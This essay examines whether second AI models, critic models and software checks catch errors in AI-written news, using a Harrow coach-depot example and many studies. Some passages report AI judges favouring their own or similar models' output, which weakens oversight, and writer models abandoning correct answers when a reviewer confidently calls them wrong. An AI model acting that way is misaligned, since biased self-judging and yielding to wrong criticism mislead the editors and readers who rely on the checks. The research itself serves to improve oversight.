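Suppose a regulator publishes a notice, dated 18 March 2026, saying that inspectors visited the Harrow depot "in early March" and found 11 coaches with overdue inspections. A model turns this into a short news story, which says that the regulator published its findings on 18 March and that the inspectors came on 4 March, a date the model invented.

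First, the pipeline prompts the same model to review the story from memory. The model has no information about Harrow, so it can check only whether the dates make sense. The invented date, 4 March, passes because it was a Wednesday and came before the notice. A stricter prompt could have the model list every claim it can't confirm. That would catch the invented date, but it would also flag the correct date, the number of coaches and probably the existence of the company. If the pipeline then prompted the model for corrections, the model might replace 4 March with 3 March, which would be just as baseless.

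Next, the pipeline gives the model the notice and prompts it to copy out the words that support each date. The model finds "18 March" at the top of the page, but for the visit it finds only "in early March". It can now flag the invented date, replace it with the regulator's wording and leave the correct date alone.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports an experiment on questions about scientists. Methods that looked for errors without evidence scored 0.53 to 0.66, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, while a checking program that had the scientists' profiles scored 0.81. The profiles helped a lot, but the score was still well short of perfect, and the result comes from one small model's answers.

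The model that wrote the Harrow story also had the notice, and still invented a date. Reviewing the draft gives the model no new information, but it is a narrower task, with an answer that other software can check. If the model gives "4 March" as a quotation from the notice, a text search will show that the notice doesn't contain those words.

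## Does a second model catch what the first one missed?

A second model catches some of the errors that the first one missed, but usually a smaller share of them than it catches of errors in general. Suppose a model invents the date of an inspection and then overlooks the error when reviewing the draft. How much it helps to send the story to another company's model next depends on how good that model is and whether it tends to overlook the same errors.

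### Why independence matters more than numbers

Suppose two reviewers each check the same 100 faulty stories and miss 30 percent of them, and a flag from either one stops a story. If their misses are unrelated, the second reviewer will miss 30 percent of the 30 stories the first let through, leaving nine. If they always miss the same stories, all 30 will get through, as many as with one reviewer.

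Most pairs fall somewhere between these extremes. The correlation r measures how far their misses coincide, from 0 for no connection to 1 for a complete match. If the first reviewer's miss rate is a and the second's is b, then:

share that both miss = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

The first part, ab, is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The rest is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If both miss rates are 30 percent, ab is 0.09 and the square root is 0.21.

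| Correlation | Calculation | Faulty stories that survive, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 + 0 × 0.21 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 | 19.5 |
| 1 | 0.09 + 1 × 0.21 | 30 |

Suppose each reviewer misses 30 of 100 flawed stories. Ten reviewers who all miss the same stories would let 30 through, while two whose misses are unrelated would let through nine on average. Adding one reviewer who misses different stories can therefore help more than adding several who miss the same ones.

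Independence also increases false alarms, because the same formula applies to them. If each reviewer wrongly flags 10 percent of sound stories, a pair with uncorrelated errors will stop 19 percent of them, compared with 14.5 percent at a correlation of 0.5 and 10 percent at 1. If the publisher instead stops a story only when both reviewers flag it, the uncorrelated pair will stop just 1 percent of sound stories but catch only 49 of the 100 faulty ones.

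### How alike are models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but using models from different companies did not guarantee different errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

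The 60 percent covers only cases where both models have failed, so it is not the r in the formula. If they fail in different ways, the pipeline can still detect a problem from their disagreement.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured r. They gave 15 open models the same true and false claims and counted how often two models both accepted a false one. In their main comparison, they used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed, at 9.8 percent for same-family pairs and 8.9 percent for different-family pairs. With another type of classifier, the share was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9 percent compared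 with 8.4 percent.

The formula shows why the lower correlation helped so little. In the example with 30 percent miss rates, reducing r from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the number of stories that get past both reviewers from about 16.6 to 14.5. If r stays at 0.36 but the second reviewer's miss rate falls to 15 percent, only about 10.4 get through. A publisher choosing a second model should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

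In these tests, the less accurate model exposed only about two-fifths of the more accurate model's errors. The two models could share more errors in a news pipeline, because Gorbett and colleagues gave both models fixed claims, and a model may be more likely to accept a claim when another model has written it into a fluent story.

### Panels of models

A publisher might reasonably add several reviewing models instead of one. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task quite close to checking a claim against a source. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people.

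The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same amount of information:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges. Nine judges are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. As k grows, the result approaches 1/r, or about 2.6, so even a hundred such models would be worth fewer than three independent ones. Kohli's figure for human annotators on the same task was 5.8.

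The nine-model panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best single member. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong about one time in 11, so a publisher could easily put too much trust in nine approvals.

All the models in a large panel can also fail on the same question, which the two-reviewer formula can't capture. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that they all failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems. That is 5.2 percent, compared with the roughly 2.1 percent predicted from correlations between pairs of models. Chen estimated that the models all failed together on 12.7 percent of science questions without multiple-choice options. Voting can't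 produce the right answer to any of these questions, because no model gave it. A panel of fact-checkers can do slightly better, since a checker can doubt a claim without knowing the truth.

Asking one model many times is even less informative. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77 percent of cases, at least four-fifths of the answers agreed, and in 48 percent of those cases the majority answer was wrong. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were deliberately hard, so a current model checking a council report should do much better. But a pipeline that reruns its checker until it has several approvals is still mostly measuring the checker's consistency.

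Some researchers think this literature exaggerates how alike models are, since even independent models would tend to fail the same hard questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) estimated the difficulty of each question from the results of many models, and much of the unexplained correlation disappeared. Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, and found that it explained only 7 percent of the panel's shortfall compared with independent voters. Both results can be true if some items are hard for models in general but not for people.

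A false claim that both reviewers miss reaches readers, and the remedy depends on why they missed it. If the claim is hard for every current model, a third model will probably miss it too, and the pipeline would need better evidence or a human reviewer.

### Judges that favour familiar text

One argument for using a different model is that models are biased towards their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models rated their own text above text by other models or people, even when human judges considered the two equally good. The better a model was at recognising its own text, the stronger its preference.

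A second model from the same company may still be biased towards the first model's output. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tested panels drawn from four model families and found that judges from all four favoured their own family.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader version of the same problem. The researchers had nine models mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 percent of the answers from a more accurate Llama model. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

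A model judging without an answer key has to rely on what it believes, so it tends to approve mistakes it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that, for this reason, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

### What critics catch and what they invent

A useful critic model catches errors without raising many false alarms. One that reports 50 problems in every story would catch nearly everything and be useless. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) is unusual in measuring both errors caught and false alarms. Researchers at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out problems in computer code. To test it, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written.

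CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of these bugs than the contractors who reviewed the code, who typically had five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per review. But the models also reported more bugs that didn't exist and made more trivial complaints. The researchers could adjust the length of CriticGPT's lists, and longer lists included more real problems but also more invented ones. When contractors edited CriticGPT's list, a step that a fully automated pipeline leaves out, the result contained fewer invented problems than the model's own list and about as many real ones.

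CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a person had rated flawless. When it flagged a problem, a second rater who saw its report gave the answer a substantially lower rating in 24 percent of cases. Second raters without CriticGPT's help did so for only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT therefore found faults that the first rater had missed, but about three-quarters of its reports did not lead to a much lower rating.

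Newer models have been tested in a similar way, on ordinary text as well as code. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) reused the 30 items and 150 planted errors from the earlier experiment on fresh sessions. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the items, and Song added reviewers from OpenAI and Google. None of the reviewers in the table saw the original instructions.

| Reviews | Planted errors found, out of 150 |
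|---|---|
| One by Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 |
| Two by Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 |
| One by each of these models | 85 |
| One by each, plus one by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 |

A mixed pair of reviews, one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, found 21 more errors than two reviews by Claude. However, GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, finding as many errors in one review as Claude did in two. On the 29 items where Song could compare them, the mixed pair found 82 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the gain came from using a different model and how much from using a better one, but it does show that a third reviewer can add little.

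If the two models' misses had been unrelated, the mixed pair would have found about 96 errors. It found 85, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.31, close to what Gorbett and colleagues measured with a quite different method. The 85 is also on the high side, since other runs of the same mixed pairing found as few as 67. The matching was again automatic, so all these counts are approximate.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap second model, found 20 to 24 percent of the errors per review, fewer than the 27 percent Claude found in a fresh session.

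Song also ran a small test on 12 news articles that PolitiFact had checked, with 43 known errors. Over three runs each, GPT-5.4 found 77 percent of the errors and Claude found 56 percent, and together they found 86 percent. But only 13 to 16 percent of each reviewer's findings matched a known error, though some of the others may have been real faults that PolitiFact did not list. An editor would have had to read six or seven findings to reach each known error, and might have started to ignore them, as the warnings at Acutus were ignored.

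### When the writer obeys a wrong critique

Many pipelines send a critique back to the writer model for a corrected draft, which can add errors to a correct story. Suppose the reviewer model marks a correct count of 11 overdue coaches at Harrow as wrong because an old report gave the number as nine. The writer model may then change 11 to 9.

In at least 136 of the false alarms in Song's experiment, an OpenAI or Google model flagged a feature or tool in Claude's text as nonexistent, probably because the model had not learned about it. A model reviewing news could likewise flag a correct reference to a minister who took office last week.

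Writer models can be too willing to accept mistaken criticism. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a reviewer rejected a correct answer of 17 to a geometry problem with a confident but irrelevant argument, and the writer changed it to 7. The weakest reviewer in the paper instead approved an answer of 6 when the correct answer was 133, and restated the writer's reasoning in polished language.

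A critique can make a model abandon a correct answer without offering any argument. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 abandoned about 30 percent of their correct answers when told only that they were "incorrect". They abandoned none when the critique discussed their reasoning without giving a verdict. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a chemistry model told that it was wrong gave up 22 to 32 percent of its correct answers and fixed only about 6 percent of its wrong ones.

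Suppose a draft news story has 50 claims and one is false. The reviewer catches the false claim 70 percent of the time and wrongly flags 4 percent of the others, or about two per story. If the writer replaces 30 percent of the wrongly flagged claims with something false, the review adds about 0.6 errors to the average story and removes at most 0.7. The net reduction is at most about 0.1 errors per story, even though both of the reviewer's rates look respectable.

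Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, counted both kinds of change when Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reviewed programs. In each review, the model saw one of 116 programming problems and a draft solution, and had to return a final version without running the code.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before | Fixed | Broken | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 83 | 26 | 5 | 104 |
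| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 | 6 | 98 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 | 3 | 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 | 13 | 96 |

Claude was the stronger programmer on these problems, and its reviews helped GPT-5.5 a great deal, but GPT-5.5's reviews of Claude's work did more harm than good. Claude's drafts had only ten errors and 106 correct programs, so a reviewer had far more chances to break a program than to fix one. In the cases Xiang and colleagues read closely, helpful reviews tended to repair one detail, while harmful ones often replaced a working method with a new one.

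The best pair solved two fewer problems than Claude did alone and cost nearly twice as much. A publisher that can afford the stronger model as a reviewer should first consider having it write the stories.

The instructions probably contributed to the damage, because they required the reviewer to produce a program even when it had no objection. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking it to decide first whether to intervene. For a news pipeline, I would go further and let the writer change a flagged claim only when the reviewer supplies a passage that contradicts it. The reviewer in the Harrow example would then have had to supply the old report, and the date would have shown that it was outdated.

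### Do stronger models solve the problem?

Better models make fewer mistakes, but if the remaining mistakes are also becoming more alike across models, a second model may still miss the first one's errors.

Two of the larger studies suggest that more accurate models are more likely to share wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found this even after allowing for company and architecture. Goel and colleagues found the same trend when they grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared only models from different developers. Both studies relied on multiple-choice questions and on models that are now old.

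A newer result suggests the opposite. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on commonsense questions that included a misleading detail. The weaker open models failed on largely the same questions, while Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the 12, had the most unusual set of failures. The test covers only one narrow type of question, but it shows that strong models don't necessarily make the same mistakes.

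Suppose the pessimists are right and errors become both rarer and more alike. In an illustrative case, each reviewer's miss rate falls from 30 to 10 percent, while the correlation between their misses doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. Out of 100 faulty stories, the number that survive both reviews falls from about 15 to about 6. But the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second reviewer catches also falls, from 49 to 36 percent. Stronger models can therefore make the pipeline safer while making the second review less worthwhile.

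The errors that remain are also harder to notice, because no checker flags them. If many publishers rely on the same few models, one false claim could pass the checks at every publisher.

### When a second model adds most

A second model can help most when it is at least as capable as the model that wrote the drafts and the drafts still contain a fair number of errors. Both conditions held when Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's drafts in the programming test.

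The type of text seems to matter too. In Song's experiment, every reviewer from another company scored higher than every Claude review on technical tutorials, using a score that counted both errors found and false alarms. On code, however, Claude was the best reviewer of its own work. News stories are closer to tutorials than to code, but ten tutorials is a small sample.

Different evidence may help more than a different model. Kohli's nine models read the same pairs of sentences and made many of the same mistakes. If the Harrow writer worked from a news agency's summary that gave the wrong date, a checker with the regulator's original notice could catch the error, even if both ran on the same model.

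Extra documents can also prevent false alarms. *ExComm* (2026), a system in which several agents work on a problem together, gives its critic a reference solution because a critic that can't see information such as web search results is prone to misjudge the work. A publisher has no reference solution for a new story, but it can give the checker everything the writer used and some material the writer didn't have.

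A publisher can test whether its second model is worth the money by planting errors in drafts. It would give the second model only the faulty drafts that the first check missed, and count how many the model catches. That count is much more useful than the second model's overall catch rate, or than a rejection rate like the one-in-six figure at *VG*. The publisher should also run clean drafts through both checks and count how many correct claims the writer changes in response.

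Gorbett and colleagues describe a test that takes less work and suits live stories, where nobody knows the right answers. The pipeline asks both models, separately, whether a claim is true and whether its opposite is true, such as "the depot had more than ten overdue coaches" and "the depot had ten or fewer". If both models accept both statements, they share an error, and no one has to look up the facts to prove it. The test gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because two models will pass if they consistently accept the same false claim and reject its opposite. Depending on the type of question, it exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the models' shared errors, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes.

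## Can software check facts and quotations?

Software can compare a draft with its source documents fairly well, and it can check very reliably whether a transcript contains a quotation. It is much worse at determining whether the documents are true.

Most automated fact-checkers split a draft into single claims, choose which ones to check, find evidence, decide whether it supports each claim, and act on the result. Three earlier systems shaped this approach. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) describes how FActScore (2023) broke generated text, typically biographies, into small factual claims and compared each one with a reference source. SAFE (2024) ran Google searches for each claim instead. MiniCheck (2024), a small model trained on artificial examples, matched the much larger GPT-4 at judging whether a document supports a claim, which made it inexpensive to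 check every sentence.

### Splitting the draft into claims

Suppose the Harrow Coaches story says that inspectors visited the depot in early March and found 11 of the company's 46 coaches overdue for brake inspections, according to a notice published on 18 March. That sentence contains at least four claims: when the inspectors came, how many coaches were overdue, how large the fleet is, and when the regulator published the notice. The notice supports three of these but doesn't give the size of the fleet. A checker that judged the sentence as a whole might pass it because the notice supports most of it.

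Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, describe a commercial checker that combines the answers of three models. On summaries of news articles, it correctly judged 15 that one of its models got wrong when working alone. In eight of those cases, the improvement came from reading the summary one sentence at a time, which isolated a single wrong detail. (AI agents classified these cases, and Hobbs and Hinson sell the system.)

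Splitting can also distort a claim, for example by turning "The director denied forging certificates" into "the director forged certificates". *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI answers about the news, first collects every claim that might be checkable, then keeps only those that make sense alone, are specific enough to check, contain a single assertion and preserve the original meaning. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) avoids splitting errors by checking whole sentences, and counts a sentence as unsupported if any part of it is.

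### Which claims are worth checking?

A publisher can afford to check every claim against its source. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) puts the cost of a thousand checks at $8.93 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and about five cents with Jev, a specialised model that returns a verdict without writing any text. Checking a story with 50 claims would cost about 45 cents with GPT-6 Astra or about a quarter of a cent with Jev.

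Checking claims against outside sources can cost far more. Huang and colleagues' checker, DeepFact-Eval, searches the web and reads the documents it finds. It cost $1.16 per claim, or $58 for the same story. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the cost to 21 cents per claim but lowered accuracy from 83 to 76 percent.

Fact-checking organisations have tools that could help a publisher choose which claims to check. Full Fact in Britain and Maldita in Spain use language models to pick out claims from millions of sentences, and a newer version ranks the claims by the harm they could do, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026). One of Full Fact's experimental tools looks for health claims in videos. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* explains that this tool is only meant to find claims worth checking, not to decide whether they are true.

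The checker can't catch a false claim that the selection step has dropped. If selection keeps 70 percent of the false claims and the checker catches 80 percent of those, the pipeline catches only 56 percent of all false claims.

### How good are source checks?

Models add unsupported claims even when they have the source document. Hobbs and Hinson cite a summarising test by the company Vectara, in which the latest models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic had hallucination rates of 6.5 to 19.2 percent in October 2026. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, did better than all of them, at 5.6 percent.

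The main public benchmark for catching such claims is LLM-AggreFact. Its test set has 29,320 claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. The score is the average of the catch rate and the share of supported claims that the checker correctly accepts:

balanced accuracy = (catch rate + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2

Guessing scores 50 percent. In November 2026, the best systems, including GauntletScore, scored about 79.5 percent. The table compares GauntletScore with one of its models used alone.

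| Claims tested | Checker | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer summaries of news articles | GauntletScore | 57.9% | 5.0% |
| | One model alone | 36.8% | 2.6% |
| One-sentence news summaries | GauntletScore | 85.0% | 35.1% |
| | One model alone | 75.1% | 23.5% |
| Average of all 11 datasets | GauntletScore | 77.2% | 18.1% |
| | One model alone | 66.6% | 10.9% |

The longer summaries most closely resemble the output of a pipeline that rewrites other outlets' news. Of 558 summaries, 57 contained something the article didn't support. GauntletScore caught 33 of these and wrongly flagged 25 sound ones. A pipeline that blocked every flagged summary would publish 500, 24 of them faulty, cutting the share of faulty summaries from about 10 to 5 percent. However, 57 faulty summaries is a small sample, and the collection dates from 2023. Newer models may make subtler mistakes.

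Checkers with similar scores can make different errors. Do Rosario and Atef, who work for the AI company CustomGPT.ai, gave Jev and GPT-6 Astra the same 495 claims, and the models' balanced accuracy differed by less than a point. But Astra missed 14 percent of the unsupported claims and Jev missed 23 percent. The researchers' counts imply that Astra caught 18 more unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 25 more supported ones. A publisher might reasonably prefer Astra for checking accusations and Jev for checking football results. Giving Astra more time to reason reduced its misses only slightly, from 14.1 to 13.1 percent.

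A source check also has to confirm that the source supports the claim, not just that it exists. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series, a way of approximating a mathematical function, is a finite sum. The claim cites a calculus textbook, and the link leads to a page about Taylor series, but that page defines them as infinite sums. A pipeline that checked only the link or the topic would approve the claim.

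That contradiction is plain, but overstatement can be harder to spot. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), which tested models on document tasks typical of newsrooms, warns that the models may make confident claims that go beyond their sources. For example, if the notice says that Harrow "may have" missed inspections and the draft says that it did, every name and number in the draft still matches the notice.

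### How good are outside checks?

Huang and colleagues compared several outside checkers on 621 sentences from AI-written research reports. SAFE, running on GPT-4.1, judged 56 percent correctly, while DeepFact-Eval, running on the newer GPT-5, judged 87 percent correctly. The published scores imply that both caught about 80 percent of the unsupported claims. SAFE scored lower mainly because it also rejected 59 percent of the supported claims, compared with 8 percent for DeepFact-Eval. SAFE relies on short snippets from a search engine, and checkers of this type often treat a claim as unsupported when the search finds nothing.

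Rejecting claims that don't appear on other websites would be a serious problem for original reporting. If a newspaper is the first to report the Harrow inspections, the checker would find no confirmation elsewhere and reject the story.

DeepFact-Eval's 87 percent may be too high. Experts revised the benchmark's labels over three rounds when an AI system raised a convincing objection, and in two of those rounds the system was DeepFact-Eval. The researchers had good reason to allow revisions, because experts working alone on hidden test claims in their own fields had been right only 61 percent of the time. About 84 percent of those claims contained a planted error, so rejecting every claim would have been more accurate. After reviewing the AI systems' evidence, the experts reached 91 percent.

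Wilde and colleagues tested an AI fact-checking agent with web access, running on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, on about 300 news claims that fact-checking experts had labelled. The claims came from AI answers, not newsroom drafts. The published averages imply that the agent caught roughly three-quarters of the claims the experts considered false and rejected roughly a quarter of the rest.

The experts often disagreed with one another too, with agreement of only 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the software had rejected and the experts had accepted. In 60 percent of these cases, they found the software was right or the claim was at least debatable. One of these claims was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

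These test claims must have been unusually hard, because the same checker flagged only 0.9 to 4.3 percent of the claims in the four models' ordinary answers. But it still flagged at least one claim in 41 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's answers, which averaged 17 claims each. It did so in only 9 percent of GPT-5.5's answers, which may be partly because the checker also ran on GPT-5.5. A publisher that blocked every text with a flagged claim could therefore block much of its output.

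Some of a checker's apparent errors are errors in the benchmark. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found wrong and ambiguous labels in fact-checking benchmarks. When Huang and colleagues re-examined the cases where the checker DeepFact-Eval disagreed with two older benchmarks, its estimated accuracy rose from 85 to 95 percent on one and from 82 to 93 percent on the other. But they re-examined only the disagreements, so any case where the checker and the label agreed on a wrong answer still counted as correct.

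### Der Spiegel's fact-checking tool

*Der Spiegel* has one of the world's largest fact-checking departments but publishes too many articles a day to check them all. According to the Online News Association's *Case Study*, the department built a tool to do the initial check. A fact-checker pastes in an article, and a language model extracts the names, dates, places and other factual statements. AI agents compare these statements with the model's knowledge and with web search results, and give each a confidence score. A fact-checker then investigates the statements with low scores.

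This tool might have helped with Relotius's 2015 story, which a reader debunked with simple searches. It would have been less useful for claims he said were based on his own observations. The case study describes a test version from 2024 and gives no error rates. According to the case study, *Der Spiegel* would also have to meet data protection and security rules before using confidential research material in the checks. Without that material, the tool can't do a full source check on an investigation.

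### What to do with a flag

When a checker flags a claim, the pipeline can hold the story, delete the claim or replace it with the source's wording. Deleting is the riskiest option. Suppose Harrow denied an accusation to the newspaper by phone, and the denial isn't in the documents. A checker might flag the denial as unsupported, and deleting it would leave the accusation in the story without Harrow's response.

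GauntletScore counts evidence against a claim only if two of its models agree, which reduces false alarms but lets more errors through. Its approvals are most reliable when its two cheaper models are both confident that a claim is supported. In the benchmark, 98.7 percent of those approvals were correct. But only a fifth of the claims met that standard, so a publisher that required it for every sentence would publish very little.

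Ordinary code is better for some checks. American City Business Journals, a publisher of local business news, at first let a model do the calculations for stories based on public records, but the model invented numbers. The company now uses AI to organise messy records and ordinary code for the arithmetic, according to Consumer Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026* (2026). Code could also catch the mixed-up days of the week that Columbia Journalism Review found in the *Sacramento Bee*'s AI-assisted evening roundups.

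Comparing numbers in two texts is harder than it looks, however. GauntletScore has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. When this rule decided the verdict, it rejected 29 unsupported claims but also 107 supported ones. Such a simple rule can easily reject a claim of "about a quarter" because the source has "11 of 46".

### Matching a quotation with the transcript

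A direct quotation is easier to check, because its words should appear in the recording or document it came from. A program can look for an exact match without a language model. It removes unimportant differences, such as extra spaces and the style of quotation marks, then searches the transcript or document for the quotation.

*Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) used this kind of test on quotes that models had extracted from ten interviews. Only 47 percent of GPT-5.4's quotes matched exactly, or 59 percent ignoring punctuation. The sample is tiny, and GPT-5.4 could probably do much better if told to copy word for word, which the instructions didn't require. A publisher should include that instruction in the prompt and still check the result.

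The program also needs a list of the quotations in the draft. *Toward AI-Powered Source Audits*, in Columbia Journalism Review, describes a test of seven models on this task by the Tow Center, Columbia University's digital journalism research center. The researchers used 20 *New York Times* and Associated Press articles about the war in Afghanistan, in which people had already marked every quote and paraphrase. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, both scoring 94 percent on a measure that combines the share of quotes a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct.

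In an earlier run on the same articles, ChatGPT found 230 of 251 quotes. At that rate, about one quote in 12 would never reach the checking step. The researchers also refined their prompts over several rounds, apparently on the same 20 articles, so scores on new articles could be lower. The test measured only whether models could find quotes in published articles, not whether anyone had said them. Searching for quotation marks is a useful backup for direct quotations, but it would miss paraphrases.

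Editors often alter quotations in legitimate ways, which exact matching can't handle without extra rules.

| What happened to the quote | Result of a plain exact match | What the pipeline can do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone removed an "um" | Fails | Ignore a fixed list of filler words |
| An ellipsis replaced some words | Fails | Match each part separately and in order |
| An editor added a word in brackets | Fails | Match the rest and check the added word separately |
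| Someone translated it | Fails | Match the original sentence, then check the translation |
| The draft names the wrong speaker | Passes | Match the speaker's name as well |
| The transcript is wrong | Passes | Compare it with the recording |

Trimming a quotation can change its meaning even when every remaining word is genuine. The *Berlingske* article quoted economists without their phrase "despite uncertainty". If an ellipsis had marked the cut, a program that matched each part separately would have passed the quote. The pipeline should therefore also show a model the full passage and ask whether the missing words change the meaning.

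When a quotation is translated, the pipeline can require the draft to include the original sentence in a hidden field. If the Harrow mechanic spoke Polish, an exact match could confirm his Polish words, but a model or a translator would have to judge the English version.

Software that checks quotations needs to check the speaker as well as the words. The first version of the Reuters Institute's conference report attributed a quote from Elfredah Kevin-Alerechi, who works for a small Nigerian newsroom, to Ryan McNeill of Reuters. A search for the words alone would have missed the error.

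A quotation can be genuine and still not support the sentence it accompanies. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested medical claims separately for whether the quote was genuine and whether it supported the claim. When GPT-5.4 mini gave a word-for-word quote, another model judged that it supported the claim 62 percent of the time by a strict standard and 99.5 percent by a lenient one. By the strict standard, support fell from 77 percent for claims under 25 words to 52 percent for claims of 35 or more, which is another reason to split long sentences.

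Carrier Atlas' *Editorial Standards* describe a quote check already in use at a trade news site. The software compares every quoted passage with the source text, and a draft that fails can't be published unless a reviewer overrides the result. The check runs again after every edit, whether a person or AI made it. This should catch the problem Rosenbaum described, in which AI changed quotes between rounds of editing. The site also has a staff member read every article. A fully automated version would have to block failed drafts without allowing an override.

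### The Poilievre quotation

The false quote in the *New York Times* shows how much a software check depends on which document the software searches. The quote had Pierre Poilievre telling "turncoats" to resign "tonight" and run in a by-election "tomorrow".

Quote-checking software can work correctly and still approve a quote that isn't in the speech, if the pipeline has saved the AI tool's answer as the source document. The quote came from that answer, so it matches, and the story is published. If the pipeline instead follows the tool's link to the video, transcribes the speech and searches the transcript for the quote, it finds no match and holds the story.

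Checking the meaning instead of the exact words might not have caught the error. The replacement quote came from an April speech in which Poilievre said constituents should be able to petition to remove politicians who switch parties. That is different from telling the politicians to resign at once, but both statements oppose party-switching, so a lenient checker might treat one as support for the other.

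The pipeline should record where each document came from and never accept a model's summary as evidence of someone's exact words. It can reasonably make an exception for machine transcripts because speech recognition is designed to reproduce a speaker's words, although it can get them wrong. Cyca uses transcription software only to find the right passage, which she then transcribes herself.

A failed match doesn't prove a quote is invented. The newspaper had dated Poilievre's remark to March, and a search of his March speeches would also have missed the genuine April quote. Holding the story would still have been right, since the date was wrong.

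### When the documents are wrong or incomplete

Sometimes the source document is wrong. A story Cyca edited for *The Narwhal*, a Canadian magazine, misstated the size of a new protected area in Nunavut because the official press release had the wrong figure. That figure would have passed a source check. An outside check might have caught the error if it used the legal boundaries, but not if it relied on other articles based on the same release.

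An expert can also be fake. "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus, appeared in the media more than 30 times in a few months, giving advice on subjects from grief to nursery colours. Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, could not verify that she exists. Her profile photo and much of her output appear to be AI-generated. Her online profiles all led back to a company that sells paint-by-numbers kits, and she did not reply to requests to verify her identity. Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts, removed her.

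An exact match would pass every quote that an outlet had copied correctly from her emails. A simple web search could make things worse, since it would find her in *Forbes*, *Glamour* and *Vice*. Like Margaux Blanchard's bylines, these articles are not independent evidence that she is real. GauntletScore sensibly counts evidence from the same origin only once. Software could apply that rule here by ignoring articles that merely quote her and looking for a clinic, a university post or a professional registration. It could also consult the list in Waugh (2026), in *Named*, of more than 50 apparently fake experts who together appeared over 1,000 times, though the list would miss newly invented names.

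Claim-by-claim checking is also poorly suited to catching misleading omissions. Suppose the regulator cleared Harrow a month after the inspection, and the story leaves this out. Every claim in the story would still pass because each one is true. Missing information was the most common complaint in Maier and Meyer's newspaper survey.

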